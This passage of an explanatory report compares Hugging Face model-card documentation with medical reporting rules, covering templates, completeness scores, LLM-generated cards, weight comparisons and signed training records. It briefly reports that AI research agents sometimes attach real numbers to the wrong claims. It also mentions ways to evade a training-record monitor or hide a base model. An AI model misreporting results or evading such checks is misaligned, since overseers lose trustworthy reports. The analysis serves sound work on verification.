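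Reporting still seems slow even for approved drugs. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, looked at 6,763 studies of drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that results took more than a year to post on average. Some of those delays were legal, since sponsors can get an extension for a drug that isn't yet approved.

The FDA sends formal warnings more often than it used to, but still rarely. Wicks and Clissold counted 232 pre-notices by April 2026. The FDA sent about 174 of these in the five years after Ramachandran and colleagues' count, or about 35 a year, far below the 250 that the petition had asked for. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* list of notices showed eight formal notices since 2021, none dated 2025, and listed no fines. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the FDA sent noncompliance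 letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October 2026.

It is uncertain whether the pressure will continue. Makary resigned in May 2026, and his acting successor has since resigned too (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). When an agency has discretion over enforcement, a new head can drop it without changing the law. The Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford has a public tracker, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, that doesn't depend on who runs the FDA. DeVito and colleagues set it up to name every overdue trial and its sponsor, and the institute was still updating it in November 2026.

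### Checks by a program and checks by a person

A program can check whether a paper has an archive number or whether a trial has posted results, which made it practical for the NIH to tie deposits to tens of thousands of grants. The journal editors promised to read registry entries themselves because a program can't reliably tell whether an entry is informative.

Even a simple check can require judgement about who has to comply. DeVito and colleagues wrote software that used public registry data to pick out the trials covered by the law, leaving out doubtful cases. The FDA told the petitioners that no algorithm could do this reliably, so its staff had to check confidential documents by hand before sending a letter. Both positions are reasonable, because a research group can leave out some trials, but a regulator that threatens the wrong sponsor with a fine may have to defend the mistake in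 court.

A hub with a rule for fine-tuned models would face the same difficulty. Its software could detect a blank base-model field, but not whether the model was a fine-tune with a missing entry or one trained from scratch. The hub could partly solve this by requiring every uploader to say whether the model is a fine-tune. Uploaders could still answer falsely, but they could no longer skip the question.

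None of these cases shows what would happen if a funder made payment depend on a full ARRIVE checklist. If assessors disagreed as often as they did at *PLOS ONE*, a researcher would have good reason to complain when one assessor's opinion delayed their salary funding.

The results registry combines the two kinds of check. A program can check whether a sponsor has submitted results, and staff at the National Library of Medicine then review them before the entry is final. DeVito and colleagues cite earlier research in which results on the registry were in many respects more complete than those in journal articles about the same trials. So people who comply with a legal duty to report can produce good documents if the form requires specific data and somebody reviews the answers.

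### Who complies without a push

In DeVito and colleagues' study, the odds of reporting on time were about twelve times as high for the sponsors with the most registered trials as for those with the fewest, after adjusting for other differences. An organisation that runs hundreds of trials can employ someone to post results, while a doctor who runs only one may not learn of the requirement until the deadline has passed. The odds were also three times as high for companies as for universities and other sponsors outside industry and government.

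Most of the usable models on Hugging Face come from individuals, who are more like that doctor than like a drug company. A law that relied on occasional fines would mostly reach companies with legal departments, which already tend to write longer model cards. Hugging Face doesn't pay individual developers a yearly instalment that it could delay, as the NIH did, but they do need it to accept their files. To use that as leverage, Hugging Face would have to ask for the missing items before the model goes online. Afterwards it would be in the FDA's position, having to pursue developers one at a time.

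## Do templates improve documentation or only fill it?

If Hugging Face asked developers for missing details before a model went online, it would probably use a template, a form with fixed headings or fields. In medicine, templates have made documents much more complete when people filled them in as they wrote. A checklist that authors received after finishing the paper helped much less. Many fine-tuners complete neither a template nor a checklist themselves, because their training software fills in a template for them and leaves the difficult parts blank.

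### A form that prompts the writer

The CONSORT checklist is short, but the document explaining it runs to more than 30 pages. Barnes, Boutron and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of an online writing aid tool*, suspected that authors would do better with brief instructions available while writing. Their online tool, COBWEB, splits part of a trial report into text boxes. Above each box, it shows the CONSORT item, a list of the details to give, and an example of good reporting. The list depends on the treatment; for an operation, it includes the anaesthesia and the care before and after surgery.

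The team tested the tool on 41 master's and doctoral students in public health. Each student got the protocol of a different real trial and had four hours to write up its methods in six parts. Students used the tool for three parts, chosen at random, and an empty text box for the other three. Because every student wrote both ways, differences in ability could not explain the result.

For each protocol, the researchers had listed the details that a complete account would contain. Two assessors checked for these details without knowing which parts the students had written with the tool. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 7.1 with the tool and 5.0 without it, and the plausible range for the difference was 1.5 to 2.7.

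| Part of the methods | With the tool | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trial design | 8.1 | 2.7 |
| Randomisation | 8.4 | 4.6 |
| Participants | 6.7 | 4.5 |
| Treatments | 7.1 | 5.3 |
| Blinding | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| Outcomes | 6.1 | 6.4 |

The gain was largest for trial design, where the tool had a separate box for changes made after the trial began, which few people would think to mention unprompted. There was no clear gain for blinding or outcomes. Barnes and colleagues point out that students already did fairly well on these without help, but a score of about 6 out of 10 leaves plenty of room for improvement. The prompts for those two parts may have been less useful.

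The researchers also scored the published articles about the same trials. The students' work was about as complete as the articles when they wrote without the tool and scored 1.7 points higher when they used it, although the assessors knew which texts were published.

The test conditions favoured the tool. The students worked in a supervised session with nothing at stake, and the assessors scored them on much the same details that the tool had listed. Nobody measured whether the text was pleasant to read. The students also had a full protocol, so they only had to pick out the right details. The developer of VetChat, the invented veterinary chatbot, has no such document unless they kept notes. Students got full credit for pointing out that the protocol lacked a detail, and a documentation rule could similarly give credit for "not tested".

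### A checklist for the finished paper

Some of the same researchers tested a different tool with real authors. In *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT)*, Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues (2016) recruited 46 journals that endorsed CONSORT but did not require a completed checklist. When one of these journals requested revisions to a trial report, its letter to the authors included a link to the study's website.

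CONSORT has extra checklists, called extensions, for particular kinds of trial, such as trials of herbal medicine, and an author may need to combine several. Authors described their trial on the website. Half then got a single customised checklist, which they were supposed to follow and return to the editor. The other half got only a tool for drawing the chart of how patients moved through the trial.

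Assessors looked for the ten CONSORT items that experts considered most important and most neglected, plus five for each relevant extension. Authors with the customised checklist reported 51% of these items on average, compared with 47% for the others. The plausible range for the difference ran from two points worse to ten points better. The researchers had hoped for a gain of 15 points, which is unlikely because it lies above that range, even though the trial was smaller than planned. They could not find out how many authors returned the checklist.

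The researchers had to exclude 127 of the 324 papers that entered the trial, mostly because journals had sent the link to people whose papers did not report randomised trials. In response, *Taking advantage of unexpected WebCONSORT results* (Cobo and González, 2016) called for research on how to improve the work of editorial staff. Authors also made mistakes in more than a fifth of the remaining papers, choosing an extension that didn't apply or missing one that did.

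Customised forms therefore depend on someone classifying the work correctly. A model hub would face the same problem if it had separate forms for fine-tuned, merged and quantised models. It could automate some of the classification, since Hugging Face already infers which of these types a model is once the uploader names its base model.

### Why the results differed

Hopewell and colleagues suggest that their checklist came too late, had too many items and didn't explain how to report each one. Lateness can't be the whole explanation, because the PhD student's requests at *BMJ Open* also came at the revision stage, and those papers improved. Like COBWEB's prompts, his requests were specific and came with examples. That suggests precise instructions matter at least as much as early ones.

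The format may have mattered too. Students using COBWEB typed into boxes, so a skipped item left a visible gap, and whatever they typed became part of the text. Authors using WebCONSORT had to read a list, find the right place in a finished paper and rewrite it.

The two trials differed in too many ways to tell which feature explains their different results. Students in a quiet room are also more likely to follow instructions than researchers trying to get a paper accepted. Hopewell and colleagues wrote in 2016 that the COBWEB tool still needed testing in ordinary conditions.

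### Cancer reports with fixed fields

Pathologists have used templates in routine work for decades. After a surgeon removes a tumour, a pathologist examines it and writes a report that other doctors use to choose the treatment. These reports were traditionally free text, but many hospitals now use structured reports, in which the pathologist follows a checklist or fills in an electronic form, often with multiple-choice answers.

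In *The effects of implementing synoptic pathology reporting in cancer diagnosis*, Sluijter, van Lonkhuijzen and colleagues (2016) reviewed 33 studies comparing structured reports with free-text ones. Fourteen measured how many reports contained everything they should, and 13 of those found that structured reports were more complete. In more recent Dutch data from *Synoptic reporting increases quality of upper gastrointestinal cancer pathology reports*, 56% of 1,148 free-text reports on stomach and oesophageal cancers from 2012 to 2016 were complete, compared with 97% of 1,311 structured ones.

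The forms helped most with details that pathologists tended to forget. Free-text reports almost always gave the type of tumour, so a form could add little, but they often left out whether the cancer had spread into nearby vessels. In a study of breast cancer in Western Australia, the share of reports covering this spread rose from 31% to 97% as pathologists adopted structured reporting. But the share giving the result of one hormone test fell from 84% to 72%, so a form doesn't guarantee that every item improves.

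Structured reporting may also have changed the examination itself. Pathologists look for lymph nodes in the tissue to see whether a bowel cancer has spread, and guidelines recommend examining at least 12. In all five studies that counted them, pathologists found more nodes on average after the switch to structured reports. A pathologist who sees an empty box for the number of nodes can go back to the tissue and look again. But surgeons may also have been removing more tissue by then.

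In the one study where structured reports were less complete, the form had no place for certain codes that pathologists had been including in their free text. Some pathologists also found forms too rigid to express doubt about a diagnosis. Sluijter and colleagues think adding a free-text box solves this in most cases.

Most of the evidence comes from before-and-after comparisons, so some of the improvement may have other causes. Hospitals where a form failed may also not have published the result. Sluijter and colleagues describe all 33 studies as observational, but one, published in 2002, has "a randomised controlled trial" in its title, and it also found an improvement.

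Pathologists have several advantages over fine-tuners. They are trained professionals, they fill in the form while the tissue is still available, and a surgeon may phone them if something is missing. Their profession has also agreed on the possible answers to its questions, such as yes or no for whether a tumour has reached the edge of the removed tissue. Nobody has agreed on a set of answers to "What are this model's limitations?" However, fine-tuners already have a database in Hugging Face, while hospitals have found it hard to build and maintain databases for their forms, as Schaad, Berezowska and colleagues (2023) point out in *Impact of template-based synoptic reporting on completeness of surgical pathology reports*.

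### Cards that training software writes

Many people fine-tune models with Transformers, a free software library from Hugging Face. Its training program, Trainer, can upload the finished model and write the model card. Hugging Face's current guide for uploaders, *Sharing*, explains that the upload command automatically adds the training settings and results.

The code of an earlier version, 4.35, shows where Hugging Face's program gets the information:

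- For the base model, it uses the name under which the developer loaded the model from the hub. If the developer loaded it from a folder on their own computer and didn't supply a name, the program finds none and writes that the model "was trained from scratch".
- For the licence, it copies the base model's licence unless the developer has specified another.
- For the training data, it gives the name of a dataset that the developer loaded from the hub. If the data came from an ordinary file and the developer didn't name them, it writes "an unknown dataset".
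- It copies the evaluation results and settings from the record of the training run.

The program then adds the headings "Model description", "Intended uses & limitations" and "Training and evaluation data". Under each, it writes "More information needed".

The licence rule is a sensible default. It would have kept the original licence where Laufer and colleagues found a looser one, so those developers presumably chose a new licence or used other software. But the program doesn't check whether the new data have their own terms.

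The card for Nirwa22's *Fine_tuned_model_final* is typical of what a template produces. It lists 15 training steps, a random seed of 42 and an accuracy of 0.0022, but it does not explain what the model is for, what data it learned from or what the accuracy measures. The card for ForumCore's *finetuned_model* gives the training data as "the None dataset", because "None" is Python's marker for a missing value. A simple check for whether the card names a dataset would accept this.

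If VetChat's developer kept the forum posts in a file and used Trainer, the card would list the settings to several decimal places and describe the posts as an unknown dataset.

Developers who upload a model without Trainer's upload command can get a longer template with even less filled in. The card for mudit23's *test_model*, evidently a trial upload, contains the placeholder "[More Information Needed]" 39 times. Its only sentence about risks is stock advice that users should be made aware of them.

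### What the uploader has to do

After uploading a model, the developer replaces the placeholders by opening the model's page, clicking "Edit model card" and typing over them. Hugging Face provides menus for some metadata fields, including the licence, but the developer has to write the main text. Hugging Face also offers a form for people who would rather not edit the file directly. Hugging Face's *Building a model card*, part of a course for developers, states that cards "are not a requirement when publishing models".

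Trainer does add a reminder for developers to check the card. An automatically written card from *gpt2* (2023), a fine-tuned version of an early OpenAI model, includes the line "You should probably proofread and complete it, then remove this comment." But this line is in a hidden comment, which people see only if they open the card for editing.

The comment also contains one of the phrases that Laufer and colleagues used to identify automatically written cards, so many of the cards they found probably still contain an instruction that nobody followed.

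The longer form also has guidance for each section in hidden comments. Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* gives fuller instructions on a separate page. It divides the work between a developer, a project organiser and a "sociotechnic", someone such as a lawyer or an ethicist who can judge a technology's effects on society. One person may fill more than one role, and VetChat's developer would have to fill all three.

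The instructions for risks include the question "What are the known or foreseeable issues stemming from this model?", which is much vaguer than anything in COBWEB. An optional section has more specific questions, including whether the model is safe for children. But no question covers whether fine-tuning changed the base model's behaviour, perhaps because Hugging Face wrote the template for all kinds of models. A fine-tuner could complete every section without considering how fine-tuning affected safety, which is what users most need to know.

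### When every required field is full

Companies that use many models want documentation that their software can read. One such format is the AI bill of materials, a structured inventory of what went into a model. According to Redwerk's *AIBOM Fields Explained*, the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published 50 minimum elements for these inventories in May 2026.

OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, has a free tool called the *AIBOM Generator* that produces an AI bill of materials for any public model on Hugging Face. The tool collects whatever it can find on the model's page, arranges it in a standard format and scores the result for completeness.

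Three researchers at the University of Alabama ran this tool on every Hugging Face model with more than 100 downloads and got 97,940 usable inventories. Their results are in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*. The score has a maximum of 100 points, divided among five categories:

| Category | Points | Average share of fields filled |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% |
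| Metadata, such as the model's purpose and supplier | 20 | 40% |
| Basic details, such as name, version and licence | 20 | 82% |
| Model-card content | 30 | 19.5% |
| Links to code, papers and downloads | 10 | 68% |

For each category, the tool multiplies the points by the share of fields that are filled. It adds up the results and then subtracts a percentage if too many important fields are missing:

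score = (sum of points × share filled) × penalty factor

The penalty factor is 1 if nothing important is missing. It falls to 0.95 if five or more "important" fields are missing. Two or three missing "critical" fields cost 10%, four or more cost 20%, and a model can get both kinds of penalty. The averages in the table add up to

20 + 8 + 16.4 + 5.9 + 6.8 = 57.

Penalties took off about 5% of that, so the average final score was 54.

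The tool fills in all four required fields, which are the inventory's format, the version of that format, a serial number and the inventory's own version number. Every model therefore scores 100% on these fields and gets 20 points for them, regardless of what its developers documented.

Much of the rest is automatic too. Nearly every inventory had the same two metadata fields filled and the same three empty. Among the basic details, almost nothing but the licence varied. So fewer than three of the 60 points for the first three categories depended on what a developer chose to document. Final scores all fell between 47 and 69.

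Many of the 269 models that tied for the highest score were quantised copies of well-known models. The uploader of such a copy can keep the original developer's card, so a high score does not necessarily mean that the uploader documented anything.

### Are the blanks in the cards or in the tool?

Almost all of the 97,940 inventories had something in the description field, but only 211 (0.22%) had more than a placeholder there. None had an entry for intended use or ethical considerations. The researchers interpret these results mainly as gaps in what developers had written.

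The zeros almost certainly result from a limitation of the tool. Many model cards have a section on intended use, including Meta's card for Llama 3.1, which Hugging Face recommends to uploaders as an example. Trainer adds a heading for intended uses to every card it writes. If the tool could recognise these sections, it would surely have found at least one among nearly 98,000 models, even if only by counting a placeholder as an answer. It also found no evaluation metrics, although about one in six usable projects on Hugging Face documents some evaluation.

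The researchers acknowledge that the tool's method of extracting information may affect which fields appear. They checked 100 inventories by hand, but they compared their records with the tool's reports rather than the model cards, so the check could not have revealed text the tool missed. OWASP's *Evolving AI Transparency* (2025) lists better field checks and better automatic extraction among the project's unfinished work.

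The 0.22% is doubtful for the same reason. It would mean only about one in 460 of these fairly popular models had a useful description, which is hard to believe when the median card on Hugging Face has over 200 words. Summarising the description is an optional setting in OWASP's instructions for its tool, and the researchers don't mention turning it on, so they may have mostly counted the tool's placeholder text.

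The 19.5% score for model-card content underestimates what developers write, because several of the fields it counts could apparently never be filled. Some of the fields that raised the score, such as vocabulary size, are technical settings that a program can read from the model's files.

The nonzero figures are more informative. The tool found training datasets for 39% of models, technical limitations for 17% and a safety assessment for 10%. It found limitations for 49% of models with both a dataset and a research paper, compared with 7% of those with neither. So developers' documentation habits affect the inventory, even if the tool misses a lot.

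Whichever explanation is right, a company that relied on these inventories could miss warnings that developers had written. VetChat's developer could write a careful warning about dangerous doses, and the inventory might still omit it.

### Which entries suit a template

Templates work best when an item has a definite answer that the person or program filling in the form can easily supply. The five things users most need to know about a fine-tuned model differ a lot in this respect.

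| Item | What software can fill in | What the developer has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Its name, if it came from the hub | The name, if it came from a private folder |
| Licence | The base model's licence | Any terms attached to the new data |
| Training data | The name of a public dataset | Who wrote the data and what is wrong with them |
| Evaluation | Scores from the training run | What the scores measure and where the model fails |
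| Safety behaviour | Nothing, unless it runs a test | The test and its result, or "not tested" |

A template loses very little information about the base model and the licence. A menu is better than free text for these fields because it prevents the misspelled and ambiguous names that Stalnaker found. The developer should still have to confirm what the software has filled in, since a wrong entry such as "trained from scratch" is harder to spot than a blank.

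The other three items lose most of their content if the form has only a broad heading, which invites a vague answer. A language model that writes cards could put a fluent paragraph under each heading, but it would have no more information about the pet owners' forum than Trainer has. Narrower questions would work better, since VetChat's developer would find it hard to avoid mentioning the pet owners if asked who wrote the answers in the training data. A free-text box should follow for anything the questions don't cover, as in the pathologists' forms.

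A hub could also stop counting placeholders as answers. Chakraborti and colleagues showed that a program can filter out the common ones, so Hugging Face could show fields containing them as empty on the model's page, where the developer and users would see them.

Fine-tuning software has an advantage over journals because it is running before the work is finished. Trainer adds its placeholders at the end, when a developer may no longer remember where all the data came from. It could instead prompt the developer when training starts to describe the data and say whether they plan to test the model's refusals afterwards. The developer could still ignore both questions, but there would be time to run the test.

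## Are completed documents accurate?

A developer who answers every question on a hub's form may still get some answers wrong. Checking an answer that took seconds to type may take someone else days or be impossible. A compulsory form can therefore make documentation more complete but less accurate.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30 of 100 developers choose to name their training data, and 27 do so correctly. The hub then makes the field compulsory, and half of the 70 new entries are true. Completeness rises from 30% to 100%, while the share of entries that are true falls from 90% to 62%. Users get 62 true entries instead of 27, but also 38 false ones instead of three, and they can't tell which are which. They could be worse off than before if a false entry does more harm than a blank.

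Accuracy is harder to study than completeness because researchers need to know what really happened. In a few cases they have been able to compare a completed document with independent evidence.

### Checklists that don't match the paper

*Trials*, *BMJ Open* and *PLOS ONE* require authors to submit a CONSORT checklist, and they publish the completed form. *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported* looked at 12 randomly chosen trials from these journals. David Blanco, who later did the checking in the *BMJ Open* trial, and his colleagues checked six items that readers need to judge bias, including how the researchers produced the random sequence, how they kept it hidden and who was blinded.

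Six of the 12 trials needed a version of the checklist for their type of trial. None of their authors used one, although these versions had been available for years. The team compared the other six forms with the published papers, and only one paper matched its form on all six items. On one of the other forms, the authors indicated that they had reported how they kept the sequence hidden. In the paper, they wrote only that someone had made a card for each possible sequence and picked one blindly for each participant, which doesn't show that the assignment stayed hidden until treatment began.

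Six papers are too few to estimate how common mismatches are. Some mismatches were also minor, since the team counted information as a partial mismatch if it was in a different place from the one listed on the form. Authors may have misunderstood how much detail an item required rather than lied. But the researchers suspect that a completed form falsely reassures editors, in which case an inaccurate form could be worse than no form.

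Animal research offers similar but even more limited evidence. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* covers 250 studies from 2018, of which 18 reported following ARRIVE. None came close to full compliance. Only three papers included a completed checklist. The reviewers found inconsistencies between the checklists and the papers, and important details about animal welfare were missing or marked "not relevant".

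A much larger sample comes from AI research. EMNLP, a major conference on language technology, published the checklists for the papers it accepted in 2025, and Jinnath and Zhao (2026) analysed 3,214 of them in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* Authors answer broad questions, such as whether they used or created any datasets or software, and then questions about the details. In 281 of the 1,809 main-track papers (15.5%), they answered "no" to a broad question but "yes" to a detailed question that depended on it. For example, some said they had used no datasets or software but also said they had documented them.

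At least one answer in each of these pairs must be wrong. A program could catch such contradictions before submission, but it would miss false answers that are consistent with each other, so the true share of forms with an error is probably higher.

The form also makes "yes" the easier answer, because authors who answer "yes" to a detailed question only have to cite a section of the paper, while those who answer "no" have to explain why. Jinnath and Zhao found that the cited section sometimes didn't address the question. For instance, some authors who said they had discussed the risks of their work cited a section that covered only technical limitations. Of 2,074 explanations for a "no", 45% were empty or had ten words or fewer. Length is a crude measure, though, since a short explanation such as "we used only public data" can be good enough.

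Authors may also believe that answering "yes" helps them get published. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) describes an earlier checklist for the same field. Authors had to complete it, but they didn't have to put any of the information in the paper. They could truthfully answer "no", but reviewers could see that answer. Jinnath and Zhao cite an analysis of 10,405 submissions in which papers with more "yes" answers were accepted more often. This may be because better papers met more of the checklist's criteria, but an author who notices the pattern has a reason to exaggerate.

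### Promises to share data

Many medical journals ask authors to state whether other researchers can have their data. Authors often write that the data are available "on reasonable request", and anyone can check this claim by requesting the data.

Gabelica (2021), in *Data sharing practices among authors of biomedical publications*, tested data availability statements on a large scale by requesting the data. He collected 3,416 articles with such statements that the publisher BMC had released in January 2019. In 1,792 of them, the statement indicated that readers could request the data. He emailed these 1,792 corresponding authors in early 2021 and sent one reminder to those who didn't answer. Only 254 replied, and 123 (about 7% of those emailed) provided data.

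The authors' reasons for refusing suggest that their statements had failed in different ways. Fourteen said that the patients' consent or an ethics committee didn't allow sharing, so they had probably never been free to share the data they offered. Another 12 no longer had access to the data, perhaps because they had changed jobs, and their statements may have been true when they wrote them. One asked what the advantage of sharing would be. Some refusals were more reasonable, since Gabelica was studying whether people share data and did not need the data himself. An author with limited time might have helped someone who needed it.

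In an earlier part of his research, Gabelica requested data from 619 anaesthesiology trials, only 24 of which had a data-sharing statement. He received data for one of those 24 trials (4%) and for 23 of the 595 without a statement (also 4%). The comparison is rough because so few trials had statements, but relying on them would not have improved a reader's chance of getting data.

A policy change at surgical journals shows how reporting can become more complete without becoming more accurate. *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* compares 65 trials published before the journals adopted a data-sharing policy with 65 published afterwards. The share with a data-sharing statement rose from zero to 17%, but the researchers could get data from only two trials in each group (3%). Five of the new statements offered data on request, but none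 of those five teams replied to the researchers.

The same gap appears across medicine. *Prevalence and predictors of data and code sharing* (Hamilton, Hong and colleagues, 2023) combined 105 studies and estimated that, from 2016 to 2021, 8% of articles declared that their data were public and 2% actually had public data. Only the declarations became more common over time. Authors seldom face consequences for failing to share data they declared public. Times Higher Education's *Tackle ‘weak’ enforcement of data sharing rules, journals told* quotes researchers who describe monitoring at most journals as "almost non-existent".

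A hub would do better to require a link to the training data in each model card than a promise to provide the data. A program can check a link every month and flag it if it breaks, whereas someone has to send an email to test a promise.

### Examinations that observers did not see

Doctors' notes are a closer parallel to model cards that software fills in. Since 1995, the US agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance program for older people, has tied payment to what doctors document. Electronic records also let doctors insert ready-made text, such as a list of normal findings, with very little effort.

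*Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019) compared emergency doctors' notes with what the doctors did. Observers followed nine trainee doctors through 180 patient visits at two hospitals, recorded the conversations and noted each step of the physical examination. The doctors thought the study was about how they spent their time. Three others withdrew their data after learning the study's real purpose.

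The typical note said the doctor had asked about 14 body systems, such as the heart or the digestive system, but the recordings typically supported five. Overall, the researchers confirmed 38.5% of the systems in the notes. Much of the gap came from a stock statement that all other systems were normal, which the researchers took to mean that the doctor had covered all 14. When they ignored that statement, they confirmed 54%. For physical examinations, they confirmed 53% of the systems for which the note described something an observer could have seen.

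The doctors documented examinations more accurately for the part of the body the patient had complained about. For patients with abdominal or urinary complaints, observers could not confirm 3 of 55 documented examinations of that area, compared with 27 of 33 documented examinations of the ears, nose or throat.

Berdahl and colleagues had no comparison group of notes written without ready-made text, so templates may not be the main cause. Payment rules that reward longer notes could produce the same result. All nine doctors also came from one training programme. Still, a model hub could recreate the combination of ready-made text and a reward for length by ranking models on the completeness of their cards.

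Developers may also be most careful about the parts of a card that matter to them. VetChat's developer, for example, will probably copy the veterinary exam score correctly but has less reason to care whether the paragraph about refusing dangerous requests is still true, though a clinic would care a great deal.

### Model cards written by language models

A language model can replace the placeholders in an automatic card with fluent text, which makes accuracy more important. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) tested this on 48 popular Hugging Face models. For each model, they removed the existing card, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the remaining files and any research paper about the model, and had it write a new card. Gemini had to cite a source for every piece of information and write "Insufficient information" where the sources had no answer.

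Two language models then checked each section against the files, and a third settled disagreements. By this measure, 26 of the 48 cards (54%) had no errors. The others had between one and three incorrect sections out of more than 30, and about 2% of all sections were wrong.

That error rate is low, but the test was not very strict. One of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had also written the cards and may have repeated its own mistakes. The researchers did not check the judges' verdicts by hand. The judges sometimes had only the files that the card cited, so they could have missed contradictory information elsewhere.

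About 60% of the errors were mismatches with the cited source, such as a wrong dataset size or training setting. Another 23% were guesses that the sources did not support. The rest involved references that the judges could not verify, sometimes because the sources disagreed. The configuration file for the language model BLOOM lists a vocabulary of 250,880 entries, while the paper lists 250,680. For a version of OpenAI's speech model Whisper, the generated card used the paper's figure of 80 audio channels, but the model's configuration file has 128. A card can therefore be wrong even when its author copied a published source correctly.

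Toma and colleagues also tested an easier task, in which a language model only had to rearrange an existing card under standard headings. They told it to add nothing, but when they checked the results by hand, they found that it had added or misinterpreted something in 147 of 1,440 sections, about 10%. The section on intended users was among the worst, with problems in 15 of the 48 cards. The model often listed users such as researchers, developers, businesses and educators, whether or not the original card mentioned them. In ten cards, it copied the template's own instructions into the section on ethics.

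These 48 models were unusually easy to document. The researchers left out fine-tunes and other derivatives and chose models with long cards, and 26 of the models had a paper. When the researchers regenerated those 26 cards without the paper, the section naming the training datasets was blank in 17, and the section on why the developers chose the data was blank in all 26. Most fine-tuned models have no paper, so the best a language model could do for VetChat is to leave these sections blank.

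*MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test built from 2,541 sets of documents, each with a research paper, a code repository and a Hugging Face page for the same model or dataset. Ten language models wrote cards from the papers alone. Three other language models rated a sample of 500 cards from 1 to 5 on how well the sources supported the text. For model cards, the averages ranged from 3.4 to 4.5.

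On this scale, 3 means mostly supported with minor extrapolations and 5 means fully supported, so the scores can't be converted into an error rate. The judges also disagreed a lot. The correlation between two judges' scores was between 0.10 and 0.54, where 1 would mean the scores rose and fell together exactly. For two human experts who rated a separate set of 100 cards, the correlation was 0.44.

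Zhang and colleagues describe a trade-off between completeness and faithfulness to the sources. Their results only partly support this, because the language model that wrote the most faithful model cards also filled in the most fields. But even that model left out about 21% of the fields in the reference cards. GPT-5-Mini came second for faithfulness and filled in only 22%. Ranking language models by completeness would therefore place some less faithful ones above GPT-5-Mini.

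Both tests measured whether the sources supported the card, not whether the card was true. If VetChat's developer wrote in a text file that the model refuses to give dangerous doses, a language model could repeat that claim in the card with a correct citation, and the judges would have to accept it even if it were false.

### Which claims somebody else can check

A hub or user can check some claims in a card against the model itself, whoever wrote the card.

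| Claim | How to check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, size and file format | Read the model's files | Very little |
| Base model | Compare the weights with those of possible parents | Parents whose weights are not public |
| Licence | Find the base model and read its terms | Terms attached to the new data |
| Test scores and safety behaviour | Run the test again | Anything the test does not cover |
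| Training data | Look for signs of particular texts in the model's answers | Most of the data |
| Intended use | Ask the developer | Whether the answer is sincere |

Checking the details in the first row takes little effort and would have caught the wrong number of channels for Whisper. But these are also the details that users could most easily look up themselves.

A hub might ask developers to upload their test logs and have a program check the scores on their cards. The program has to check which model and which test produced each score, as well as whether the number appears in the log. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which examines papers written by AI research agents, shows that agents sometimes attach a real number to the wrong claim. VetChat's card could similarly give the base model's exam score as VetChat's own. Because that score would be in the log, a program that only searched for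 the number would accept it.

Running the test again avoids this problem, and it works for safety behaviour too. A clinic can check whether VetChat refuses to give dangerous doses by asking it for them, instead of relying on the developer's word. So outsiders can check the item that fine-tuners are least likely to document, though somebody has to pay for the test.

Descriptions of training data are very hard to check against the model itself. A model that can reproduce a long passage from a forum was very probably trained on that forum or a copy of it, but failure to reproduce one is only weak evidence that it wasn't, because models don't memorise most of their training data. The weights also contain no list of sources, so nobody can use them to confirm that a developer's description of the data is complete.

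### Finding the parent from the weights

The base model is easier to check because a fine-tuned model starts with its parent's weights and usually stays close to them. Two models trained separately from scratch start with random weights, so their final weights are unrelated even if the models have the same architecture and similar data.

To find the parent, a hub can first select the models whose layers have the same shapes. For each candidate, it subtracts the candidate's weights from those of the fine-tuned model and measures the size of the difference relative to the candidate's weights:

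distance = ‖child − candidate‖ ÷ ‖candidate‖

The double bars mean the overall size of a set of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. An exact copy has a distance of 0. Two unrelated sets of weights of equal size have a distance of about √2, or 1.4, because their squares add up and almost nothing cancels out. If VetChat were at 0.02 from one chat model and about 1.4 from all the others, there would be little doubt that it belonged to the first model's family.

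The exact parent can be harder to identify. Two fine-tunes of the same base model will be close to each other even though neither is the other's parent, and the distance between two models doesn't show which came first. Upload dates can help, but someone may upload an older model late. A merged model may be fairly close to several parents. An adapter has no full set of weights to compare.

A developer who wants to hide the base model can also defeat this simple comparison. In many networks, reordering the units within a layer and adjusting the next layer to match moves the weights without changing the model's behaviour. The hub would then have to match up the units before comparing the weights. Most fine-tuners have no reason to do this, so the simple comparison would be most useful for finding base models that developers forgot to name or named incorrectly.

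### Signed records of training

Some claims concern what happened during training, which outsiders can't reconstruct from the finished model. One solution is to record the process as it happens. In *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, Keita and Homan (2026) propose this for research papers, and they have built software for it called K-Veritas.

A program monitors the training run without changing it. It records the scores, the running time and how heavily the run used the hardware, and it computes digests of the code, the settings and the printed output. A digest is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the digest. An independent service then signs the record with a secret key that the researcher doesn't have, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

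Keita and Homan express the protection as a limit on the chance that a false record passes the check:

chance of passing ≤ chance of forging the signature + chance of finding two records with the same digest

With modern methods, both chances on the right are practically zero, so a researcher can't train a model, dislike the score and quietly edit the record afterwards.

But the guarantee covers only what the program monitored. A researcher could do ten runs without the program and record only the settings that worked best. Someone with control of the computer could give the program false readings, or write code that prints a chosen score while keeping the hardware busy. Keita and Homan acknowledge these attacks. Their software counts every run it detects, including failed ones, and unusual hardware activity can expose a crude fake.

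The record that model cards describe also lacks a digest of the finished weights, so a developer could attach a genuine record from one model to a different one. Existing tools for signing software, such as Sigstore and in-toto, can link a released file to the process that built it, but they don't cover test scores, so a hub would need to combine them with the record.

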